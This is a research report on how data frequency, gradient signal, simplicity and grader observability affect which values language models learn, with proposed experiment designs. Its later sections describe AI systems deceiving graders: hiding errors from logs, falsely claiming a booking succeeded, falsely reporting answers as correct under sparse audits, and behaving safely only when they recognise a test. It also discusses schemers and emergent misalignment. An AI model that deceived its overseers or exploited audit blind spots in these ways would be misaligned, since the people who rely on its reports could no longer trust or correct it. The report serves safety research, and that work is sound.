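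Kunstner and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text and grouped the words by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group. The researchers then produced the same gap with images, so it isn't peculiar to language. They started with ten common classes of handwritten digits, each with about 5,000 examples, and added roughly 10,000 new classes with five examples each. Gradient descent almost stopped improving on the rare half of the data, while Adam improved on both halves.

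Small batches might seem to be the reason, since a rare word is missing from most of them. But the gap also appeared when every step used all the data. The researchers' explanation is that one step size has to serve every word. A step large enough for the rare words would make training on the common ones unstable. They prove this for an idealised case in which each class has its own feature. After time $t$, the loss on a class with share $\pi_k$ shrinks as

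$$\text{gradient descent: }\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_k t}\right),\qquad \text{sign descent: }\Theta\!\left(e^{-ct}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Sign descent is a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size. Its rate doesn't depend on $\pi_k$.

If values A and B relied on separate network weights, sign descent would thus remove A's nine-to-one advantage. It would also make loss weights useless, because multiplying a push by ten doesn't change its direction. An experimenter who used Adam might then find that loss weight had no effect and wrongly conclude that frequency is what matters. But if the values compete for the same network weights, 45 units of push in one direction and 5 in the other add up to a push towards the frequent value, and Adam follows the sum. Kunstner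 and colleagues measured only how well the models fitted their training data, so we don't yet know how much Adam helps a rare value win a conflict test. Repeating a frequency experiment with both methods would be an easy way to find out.

### Measuring the signal in language models

Researchers have begun to record gradients separately for different kinds of training data, though mostly for tasks rather than values. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. The training tasks were programming, number puzzles, mathematics and questions about financial tables. All tasks were sampled with equal probability, so frequency did not differ between them.

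The gradients differed greatly in size even though the tasks were equally frequent. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the squared size of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. When the model instead trained on three sets of mathematics problems, simple arithmetic had a squared gradient up to 33 times as large as the others, or about 5.7 times before squaring.

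But larger gradients didn't mean more learning either. Programming had the largest gradient of the four tasks and one of the smallest gains in reward. Arithmetic kept its large gradient after it had almost stopped improving. When the researchers drew tasks with large gradients more often, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the mathematics sets fell from 69.7 to 66.0 percent, although a smaller Qwen model improved slightly. Response length didn't explain the differences, which is expected because the loss averages over tokens.

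The size of a gradient includes components that cancel out over time or change only an answer's style. An experiment on values needs to measure the component that makes the model more likely to follow the value. One way to estimate it is to keep a fixed set of probe questions for each value. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for fine-tuning. At regular intervals, a program pauses training, computes the gradient of each probe example separately, records how it is distributed over a chosen set of network weights, and then resumes training. If the value were honesty, the experimenter would compare the direction of the gradients from the honesty probes with the direction of each training update. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* also uses gradient directions, but to predict how training on one value transfers to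 another.

### Values that always pass or always fail

Reinforcement learning changes the calculation, because the model learns only from responses it produces itself. Let $p$ be the probability that a response to a given prompt follows a value, and let the reward be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then $p=\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is now the margin in favour of following the value, and the push on that margin is

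$$\frac{dp}{dm}=p(1-p)$$

A supervised example of the same behaviour would push by $1-p$. The difference is greatest for values that the model rarely follows.

| Chance of following the value | Supervised push | Reinforcement push | Groups of eight responses with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 43% |
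| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92% |

The last column shows how this works in GRPO. If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, none is better than the others, so the group provides no learning signal. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which makes the average signal roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, still zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues likewise note that the expected gradient approaches zero when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent.

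The training signal depends on how likely the model is to show the value on each prompt, rather than on average. An assistant that is always honest about history and never honest about users' poems is honest half the time on an even mix of the two, yet it gets no signal from either kind of prompt. Adding a thousand prompts about poems would raise the frequency of the value but teach the model nothing unless it occasionally answered honestly. A few supervised examples could get it to start doing so.

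Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general equation that also covers traits the reward doesn't target. For a trait that one can read off the responses, a single update changes the average level $T$ by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

where $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait and $\omega$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. A trait spreads if the responses that show it are the ones that training makes more likely. If the reward is the trait itself and $\omega$ rises in step with the reward, the covariance is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If no response shows the trait, it is zero. The equation holds for any update, whatever caused it, and $\omega$ can only be known once the update has happened. It is therefore a way of keeping accounts of a change and not a forecast.

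Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment with it that bears directly on frequency. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggested an answer to every question. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. They then tested whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

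The model saw a suggestion equally often in each of these conditions, so the frequency of suggestions can't explain any difference between them. The conditions differed in how often following a suggestion earned a reward, which is the predictivity of the rival value. Each condition had three seeds. To separate gradient signal from predictivity as well, an experimenter would have to keep the suggestions equally accurate and start from models that already follow them at different rates, such as 1, 50 and 99 percent.

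## How can a value's simplicity be varied?

A researcher can count how often a value matters in training, but can't judge its simplicity from its wording. For example, "do what the human wants" is only five words long, but *What Values May an AI Learn?* defines this as what the person would like if they knew all the consequences of the AI's actions. That is harder to compute than whether they will like a reply.

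Even a rule about numbers can be short in English but hard for a network to detect. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. "The sequence contains a 1" and "the first number equals the last" are about equally short in English, but the second rule was about 1,400 times as complex by the researchers' measure of how hard each rule is for the network to detect.

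### Four measures of simplicity

| Measure | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the verbal rule | Counts words or conditions | The network builds rules from the same concepts as people |
| Description length by probing | Trains a classifier to detect the value and adds up its errors as it learns | A value that is easy to detect is easy to follow |
| Examples needed | Trains the model on the value alone until its error is low enough | The chosen error level is the one that matters |
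| Loss at a given size of weight change | Limits how far training can move the weights and compares the errors that remain | A change of the same size costs the same in every direction |

Description length comes from the theory of sending messages. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have a model's internal representations of some texts, but only Alice has the labels, such as whether each answer is honest. She sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total number of bits is

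$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the representation of text $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $p_i$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that label after training on the earlier blocks. If the classifier learns quickly, the message is short.

Lovering and colleagues used 200,000 sequences, so Alice could send the labels in 200,000 bits without any classifier. The rule about the first and last numbers took 398,000 bits because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and predicted badly. Capping its length at 200,000 bits would halve the ratio of 1,400. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) divides the message into the bits that describe the classifier and the bits that correct its errors. The classifier's part was generally shortest for networks with random weights, from which the classifier could barely learn the features.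 A short description of the classifier is therefore evidence of simplicity only if the classifier also works.

The ranking can also depend on how many examples the researcher uses. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros, in which the label is whether a hidden selection of the digits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw digits. Suppose the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time and each string has 50 digits. The copy is useful immediately, but an ideal learner using it needs about 0.47 more bits of information for every label, however many it has seen. With the raw digits, the learner needs 50 bits in total to identify the hidden selection, and then makes no more errors. The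 copy therefore appears simpler with fewer than about 107 labels, and the raw digits appear simpler with more. Something similar could happen with values, since a model might learn a crude version of kindness, such as opening with a compliment, from a few answers but need thousands to learn the full version.

Whitney and colleagues recommend setting a limit on the loss in advance and counting the examples needed to meet it. In the puzzle, the noisy copy meets a limit of 0.5 bits per label immediately but never meets a limit of 0.1 bits. The limit still determines which representation looks simpler, but readers can see which limit was chosen and question it.

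The size of the weight change also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, but a given change in behaviour then requires a weight change of a different size.

### Recognising a value and acting on it

These differences matter in the debate about whether training favours schemers, AI systems that fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that they can have almost any goal, including very simple ones. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, replies that how much simpler this makes the model depends on what one counts. He estimates that a model with a trillion weights needs at most about a million of them to represent a concept like honesty. But a schemer also has to understand honesty, so it needs those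 weights too. A simpler goal can therefore reduce only the number of weights needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them, so the reduction might be about 50 weights.

Experiments on values also need to distinguish how easily a model can recognise a concept from how easily it can adopt that concept as a value. Training a classifier to detect honesty in the model's representations measures recognition, while fine-tuning the model on honest answers alone measures adoption. If Carlsmith is right, two concepts could differ greatly in complexity and be almost equally easy to adopt as values. A researcher who ranked them using classifiers would then overestimate how much they differ in ease of adoption.

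Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable in advance. One use of description length comes close to this. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) uses it to compare two candidate rules. After training a network on examples that fit both rules, the researcher measures how many bits it takes to send the answers each rule gives on new examples. The rule with the shorter message is the one the network already favours. This works well as a conflict test, but it can't also explain why the network favours that rule.

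No measure of simplicity is neutral. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats a complexity measure as a choice of description language, in which at most $2^k$ rules can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. A language that gives some values short descriptions must therefore give others long ones. An experimenter should choose the measure before training and also report at least one other.

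### Simplicity against evidence

Lovering and colleagues asked why models follow poor rules when they can represent better ones. Their example is BERT, which classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. In its fine-tuning data, 90 percent of the examples with this kind of overlap did have the label "implies". Yet other studies could identify who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90 percent accuracy.

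They proposed that two quantities together predict which rule a model follows. The first is the intended rule's extractability relative to its rival's, measured as the rival's description length divided by the intended rule's. The second is the share of disambiguating cases, which here are examples that fit the rival rule but not the intended one. To measure extractability, the researchers trained the whole model to detect each feature, instead of freezing it and training only a classifier on top, so the measurement is close to training the model on one rule alone.

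In the number task, the rival rule was always "the sequence contains a 2", and the researchers paired it with four intended rules.

| Intended rule | Description length, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first number equals the last | 398 |

The rival rule took about 400 bits. The networks were trained on data in which 0 to 50 percent of the cases were disambiguating. When the intended rule was "contains a 1", a share of 0.1 percent, or 200 sequences, was enough to remove all errors. When it was "the first number equals the last", the network still failed with a large share of disambiguating cases. In terms of values, the less simple value had to be distinguished from its rival more frequently in training.

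The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended rules came from three parts of English grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. The rival rules used features such as sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words, giving 20 pairs of intended and rival rules. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences that fitted both rules, and the researchers ran each condition with three random seeds. For every pair, they recorded the smallest share of disambiguating sentences (those on which the two rules disagreed) at which the model became almost perfect.

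The models needed fewer disambiguating sentences when the intended rule was easier to extract relative to its rival. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if this pattern held without exception, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended rule was easier to extract than the rival, T5 followed it even without disambiguating sentences. BERT and T5 could learn each intended rule with over 99 percent accuracy when it was taught alone, so their failures show a preference for the rival rather than an inability to learn the intended rule.

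Comparing the two rules' description lengths usually gave better predictions than using either length alone. For BERT, the correlation was only 0.44 with the intended rule's length and −0.71 with the rival's. A developer estimating how many conflict answers an assistant needs before it becomes honest would therefore have to measure the simplicity of both honesty and pleasing.

The result also holds under a different measure, at least for pretrained models. When Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with the area under the validation loss curve, the correlations for the four models above ranged from −0.56 to −0.81. For a network with no pretraining except in its word vectors, the correlation changed from −0.58 to 0.02, but this network could learn only 11 of the 20 intended rules when each was taught alone. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards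 More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Their 20 pairs differ in many ways besides extractability, as the cues in the image studies did. Fine-tuning can also change extractability. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that methods meant to stop models from relying on a shortcut made the shortcut easier to extract from their representations. Anyone who used a probe afterwards to measure reliance would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the shortcut more.

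### Why does a narrow lesson become a general one?

Emergent misalignment offers a test of simplicity. A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn "give harmful advice about medicine" or "be harmful". Both fit the training data, but the general rule is shorter because it has no condition. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the weights, and stable if the loss stays low when those weights are disturbed.

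Both measures depend on what the model already contains. Suppose that one unit of weight change makes a model harmful everywhere, and that another unit, in a perpendicular direction, switches the harm off outside medicine. The general solution then has size 1 and the narrow one has size $\sqrt2$ (about 1.4). But if pretraining had instead produced ten perpendicular directions, each causing bad advice on one topic per unit of change, the narrow solution would have size 1 and the general one $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2). The general solution would be the more efficient one in the first model and the less efficient one in the second, even though the two rules are the same in both.

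Efficiency therefore measures simplicity relative to a pretrained network, so it can't show whether the general rule is simple in itself or the model was already disposed to learn it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a disposition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one as dangerously reckless and one as carefully cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences in four unrelated subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

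When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly harmful answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced harmful answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the general solution uses something the model already had. But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the narrow solution becomes easier once the general one is blocked. The original model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the directions may not come from pretraining.

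Nadaf also tested whether the model could move in these directions without affecting its pretrained loss, an explanation close to the theory of simplicity in singular learning theory, described at the start of this report. If it could, the loss would be unusually flat along them, but the summed curvature was about seven times that of comparable random directions, so small steps had large effects. This fits an explanation based on efficiency better than one based on flatness. However, Nadaf measured curvature along directions taken from the weight changes of models that had already become misaligned, and these differ from the direction found in the original model.

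Zhang and colleagues found weaker signs of a tendency already present before fine-tuning. On 1,414 ordinary questions, the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the base model. The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule when training on risky financial advice, looking for one that led to a less broadly harmful solution. None gave a notably safer model at a similar or lower training loss, so the broad solution is hard to avoid by changing the schedule, though other changes to training might work.

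The "general" solution may be only partly general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's representations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the layer with the best result. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models. In one Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Nadaf's finding that fine-tuned models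 share one direction came from three sets of bad advice, so it may not extend to code.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the reason for the breadth "remains open", because each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods. The evidence so far suggests that an existing tendency explains much of it. Testing whether a shorter rule has an advantage of its own would require models with different pretraining histories.

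### Making a rule harder to learn

The most direct way to test simplicity is to make one value more complex and keep everything else the same. The designs below are illustrations; nobody has run them on values.

**Adding exceptions.** Suppose a training set contains 10,000 answers on 20 subjects, each divided into ten topics with 50 answers per topic. The assistant should be honest except on ten of the 200 topics, where it should please the user. In an easy version, the ten topics make up one subject, such as cooking. In a hard version, they come from different subjects, such as bread, chess openings and car insurance. Both versions have 500 exceptions, so a model that is always honest is wrong on 5 percent of the answers in either. But specifying the exceptions takes about 4 bits in the easy version (one subject out of 20) and about 54 bits in the hard version (ten topics out of 200).

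Adding more exceptions would make the always-honest rule less accurate, so the researcher couldn't tell whether complexity or predictivity had caused the result. She also shouldn't state the rule in the prompt, because a list of ten topics is longer than the name of one. If she has to state it, she can pad the shorter prompt with irrelevant text. Choosing new exceptions for each seed would keep the result from depending on the peculiarities of one topic, such as bread.

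A value can be made less simple by making it conditional. For example, an assistant could learn to be honest only when a message opens with a greeting. If half of the messages do, this halves the number of honest answers compared with unconditional honesty and adds a cue to the prompt, so more than simplicity changes. A better comparison uses two conditions that differ in difficulty but apply equally often. Half of the messages open with a greeting and, independently, half end with thanks. One group of models learns to be honest when there is a greeting. The other learns to be honest when there is a greeting or thanks but not both, an exclusive-or like the hard feature that Hermann and Lampinen used.

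Both groups see the same messages and the same number of honest answers. If the conflicts between honesty and pleasing are spread evenly, a model that always pleases makes the same number of errors in each group. The conflict test has to cover all four combinations of greeting and thanks. Otherwise, a model that became more honest overall would look as if it had learned the condition. Half the seeds should swap greetings and thanks, in case one is easier to notice.

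**Changing the vocabulary.** A researcher could also keep the rule but express it in terms less familiar to the model, for example by replacing "true" and "false" with invented words. The closest existing evidence comes from Li, Dai and colleagues, who rewrote harmful training data in another format without changing the content. In one dataset, a user asks what music the model likes, and it answers "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos." In the rewritten version, the user asks for a computer function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Models trained on the code version became broadly misaligned less often than models trained on the same content as advice or chat, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5 percent on average.

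Simplicity may not explain that reduction. The test questions resembled the advice format more than the code format, so the lesson may have been equally easy to learn from code but less likely to carry over to the test. A researcher could check this by training models in each format and testing every model in both. If the lesson is harder to learn from code, models trained on code should do worse even when tested in code. If the mismatch between training and test formats explains the reduction, each group should do best in its own format.

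A language model also usually splits invented words into more tokens, which lengthens the prompt, and it may answer wrongly because it misunderstands the question. The researcher can compare invented words with familiar phrases of the same token length and check that the model answers simple factual questions correctly in the new vocabulary. Domingues and colleagues offer a useful example of such controls. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and seed. They also measured capability, coherence and refusals.

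**Teaching the concept first.** Another approach, suggested by Lovering and colleagues, leaves the fine-tuning data unchanged but first trains the model on an intermediate task that makes a feature more extractable. For honesty, one group of models could learn to label statements as honest or dishonest, while another learns an unrelated labelling task with the same number of examples and similar text. Both groups then train on identical answers. If the group that learned to label honesty needs fewer conflict answers to become honest, extractability probably contributed to the difference. The labels must be neutral, such as A and B, and each should mean "honest" for half of the seeds. If the honest statements were labelled "good", the task would also teach the model to prefer them.

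## How can a value's observability be varied?

A researcher can vary a value's observability by changing what the grader can find out, whereas varying its simplicity means changing what the network has to work out. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) recounts a case in which people watched a robot claw through a camera and scored its attempts to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and so earned a high reward. A second camera would probably have prevented this without changing the task or the number of attempts, and an experiment on observability needs that kind of change.

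### What the grader sees and what the model can tell

Observability is easy to confuse with whether the value shows in behaviour at all. If a user already believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, an honest assistant and one trained to please will both confirm it, and even a perfect grader can't tell them apart. Only cases where the two would answer differently can help, and adding or removing those cases changes frequency rather than observability.

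A model may also be able to tell when someone is grading it. Ngo and colleagues call the underlying skill situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when making decisions. They cite something similar in very simple systems, digital organisms that evolved to recognise an evaluation, stopped their unwanted behaviour during it and resumed it afterwards. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes language models that used cues such as writing style to behave safely on prompts that resembled a test and unsafely on others. Observability is a different property, because it depends on what the grader can detect about the model rather than what the model can detect about the grader.

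An experiment on observability should therefore use the same conflict cases in every group of models, and the prompts should give no hint that anyone is grading.

### Feedback from someone who sees only part

Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of attempts, a program learns a reward from their choices, and the model trains on that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what the model learns when people see only part of each attempt.

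Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt, $o(s)$ the part that the person sees, and $G(s)$ what the attempt is really worth to her. From what she sees, she forms a belief $B(s'\mid o)$ about how likely each possible course of events $s'$ is. Her choices then reflect the average value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons, training would favour the policy (rule for choosing actions) with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. That policy may not have the highest average $G$, even if the person always reports her honest estimate.

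In their main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software while a person sees only a log. The first installation always works and is worth 1 point. The second adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can leave error messages on or suppress them, and hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$ points because the person dislikes being misled. When the log shows only the first installation, she assigns probability $p_H$ to the assistant having hidden a failure and the remaining probability to it having stopped after the first installation.

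Suppose the second installation works half the time, $r$ is 5 and $p_H$ is 0.2.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the person judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first installation | 1 | −1 |
| Tries the second with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second with errors hidden | 1 | 5 |

The person rates hiding errors highest, although leaving them visible is worth 2.5 points more to her. A hidden failure is worth −9 to her, but she sees a log with no errors, mostly assumes that the assistant stopped early, and judges it to be worth −1.

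Lang and colleagues show that hiding errors gets the best rating whenever the person's suspicion, $p_H$, is below $5/(5+r)$, which is 0.5 in this example. If her suspicion rises to 0.6, the rating for hiding errors falls to 3 and the open installation is rated higher. When they trained agents in this small world, the agents switched behaviour at the threshold the formula gives. The log is the same at both levels of suspicion, so an experimenter who hides something from a grader also has to report what the grader assumes about the hidden part. An ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's policy exactly would make no error on average, however little she saw.

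More suspicion can lead the assistant to waste effort. If the second installation works only 30 percent of the time, the best choice is to stop after the first, which is worth 1 point against 0.5 for trying. But a person with a suspicion of 0.6 rates stopping at −5, because she suspects that a quiet log hides a failure. The assistant therefore learns to try the installation with errors visible, so that she can see what happened. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They prove that when what the person sees depends only on what happened, and the best-rated policy isn't the best one, the best-rated policy shows overjustification, deceptive inflation or both. An experiment that measures only deception could miss an honest assistant that wastes effort on proving its honesty.

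### Experiments with fallible graders

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They asked 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the passage questions, depending on the training reward, and by 14 points for the programs, while correctness hardly changed. With one of the rewards, the share of wrong passage answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent.

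The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models, so they don't show what a model would learn from a hurried grader. Observability was limited in the training reward for programs, which required a program to pass only the two simplest tests for a problem, out of an average of 34. A researcher could easily vary observability by setting the number of tests to 2, 10 or all 34 and keeping everything else the same. Wen and colleagues instead compared models before and after training.

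*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward an assistant for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the models learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with everyone else. The experiment varied the share of users who rated harmful replies badly, but not observability, since every user saw the assistant's whole reply. The conversations also described each user's character, so the models could tell the users apart.

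Another task from Williams and colleagues comes closer to testing observability. A user asks the assistant to book something, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Models trained on the users' ratings learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. To measure the effect of observability, a researcher would also need to train a second group of models with users who can see the error. Williams and colleagues did use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the models began to steer users away from booking at all. Detected violations can therefore drop either because there are fewer violations or because they have become harder to detect.

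*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that varies observability most directly. An AI assistant recommends products to a simulated shopper who can't see the full specifications. One group of models trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. For other groups, the rater first saw some or all of what happened next, such as whether the product had the feature the shopper wanted. The researchers scored each shopper's real benefit from −1, for a purchase that didn't meet the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that did.

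With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell below zero. When raters saw part of the outcome, the benefit rose and ended above zero. When they saw all of it, satisfaction and benefit moved together. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while a model trained with partial hindsight said none did.

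The raters compared two services in every condition, so they always gave feedback. Liang and colleagues changed what the raters knew, and this changed which service won the comparison. Low observability here produced wrong feedback, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if the raters had left the claims they couldn't check unscored.

### Fewer corrections or a predictable blind spot?

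When a grader misses violations and gives no score, the model also receives fewer corrections. The experiments on frequency showed that the number of corrections alone affects what a model learns. If an assistant turns out less honest when graders see a fifth of its answers, the cause may be that it received only a fifth as many corrections.

Random audits show how much checking fewer answers matters by itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a checking program with a loophole that makes it accept some wrong answers as readily as right ones. The paper reports that a language model trained on this program's verdicts alone ended up with 99.4 percent of its answers accepted but only 2.2 percent correct. When the researchers also audited accepted answers, correctness reached 97.2 percent if they audited all of them and 95.2 percent if they audited a random quarter. On this simple task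 of replacing digits, removing three quarters of the audits lowered correctness by two percentage points.

The model couldn't predict which answers those audits would cover. But if a rater never knows enough to check medical claims, a model can learn that those claims go unchecked. To separate the effect of this predictability from that of losing corrections, a researcher has to compare two groups that receive the same number of corrections.

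Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions, each with one honest answer and one that pleases the user by saying something false. A grader picks the better answer in each pair, and the model trains on those choices. The researcher also gives each question one of five code letters, assigned at random so that each letter appears on 200 questions and none goes with a particular subject.

| Group | What the grader can check | Pairs with a mark | Does the code letter predict which pairs have a mark? |
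|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | All 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | No, every pair has one |
| Random loss | All 1,000 pairs, but a program discards 80 percent of the marks at random | 200 | No |
| Fixed blind spot | Only the 200 pairs with the letter K | 200 | Yes |

The difference between full feedback and random loss shows the effect of having fewer corrections. The random loss and fixed blind spot groups both get 200 corrections, so the difference between them shows the effect of making it predictable which cases go unseen.

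This second comparison could come out either way. "Be honest" and "be honest when the letter is K" both fit all 200 marks in the blind-spot group, and the rule without a condition is shorter. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o could tie harmful advice to mentions of the sea, so a model can learn a condition of this kind.

The conflict test should use new questions with all five letters and report the results for K separately. Suppose the blind-spot models are honest on 90 percent of the K questions and 50 percent of the rest, while the random-loss models are honest on 80 percent of both. The blind-spot models would average 58 percent, which would hide the fact that they are more honest than the random-loss models on the K questions, where the grader could check.

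If the 800 unmarked pairs are dropped, the blind-spot group never sees the other four letters in training, and it may answer questions marked with them oddly only because the letters are new. To avoid this, both groups could also train on unrelated pairs that carry all five letters, such as well-spelled and badly spelled answers. The letter used for the visible questions should differ between seeds, in case the choice of letter affects the results.

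Fixed pairs of answers also matter because in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, the number of corrections can change as the model improves. Two groups with 200 graded answers each could start with about 100 corrections per 200 answers, but if one improved faster, it would need fewer. A researcher who uses reinforcement learning therefore has to count the corrections as they happen.

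She also has to set the grader's blind spot in advance. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses graders that aim most of their checks at whatever the model reports as important. The model's report then affects what the grader checks, so the rule changes what training rewards as well as what the grader sees. Visibility can also drift when the grader chooses its own targets. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), an audit rule was meant to check 5 percent of answers, targeting those on which two automatic scores disagreed. The scores disagreed more often as the model changed in training, and the rule ended up auditing 8.2 percent.

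Another grader, who can check everything but whose marks are never used in training, would catch such changes. At each checkpoint, the researcher can compare the two graders' marks to calculate what share of the violations the original grader noticed.

It makes sense to start with a blind spot based on code letters and use subjects afterwards, even though subjects are more realistic. If the grader knew geography but not medicine, law, chemistry or music, the blind-spot group would get 200 corrections about geography, and the random-loss group would get about 40 in each of the five subjects. If the blind-spot models then turned out less honest about medicine, the reason might be only that lessons about geography don't carry over well, a problem that code letters avoid.

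### When unseen violations earn a reward

In the blind-spot group, the grader ignores what she can't check. If she rewards pleasing falsehoods that she hasn't noticed, the incentive changes completely.

Suppose a pleasing falsehood earns $g$ points more than an honest answer when nobody notices, and the grader deducts $c$ points when she does, with $c$ larger than $g$. Let $q$ be the share of falsehoods that she notices. The average advantage of a falsehood over an honest answer is then

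$$\text{unseen answers ignored: } q(g-c),\qquad \text{unseen answers rewarded: } g-qc$$

If training ignores unseen answers, honesty earns more reward than dishonesty at any $q$ above zero, and lower observability only weakens the training signal. If training rewards unseen answers, dishonesty earns more once $q$ falls below $g/c$. With $g=1$, $c=4$ and $q=0.2$, dishonesty's advantage is −0.6 in the first case and +0.2 in the second. Two experiments that both hide 80 percent of violations could therefore push models in opposite directions.

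Graders also make the reverse mistake. *What Values May an AI Learn?* notes that a grader may wrongly think an honest answer is false and mark it down. If this happens to a share $f$ of honest answers, $q$ in the second formula becomes $q-f$. With $f=0.05$, the advantage of a falsehood doubles to 0.4. A researcher who varies observability should therefore report both error rates.

In an IBM Research example of rewarded violations, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct, and an audit sometimes checked the report. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim their answers were correct whether or not they were.

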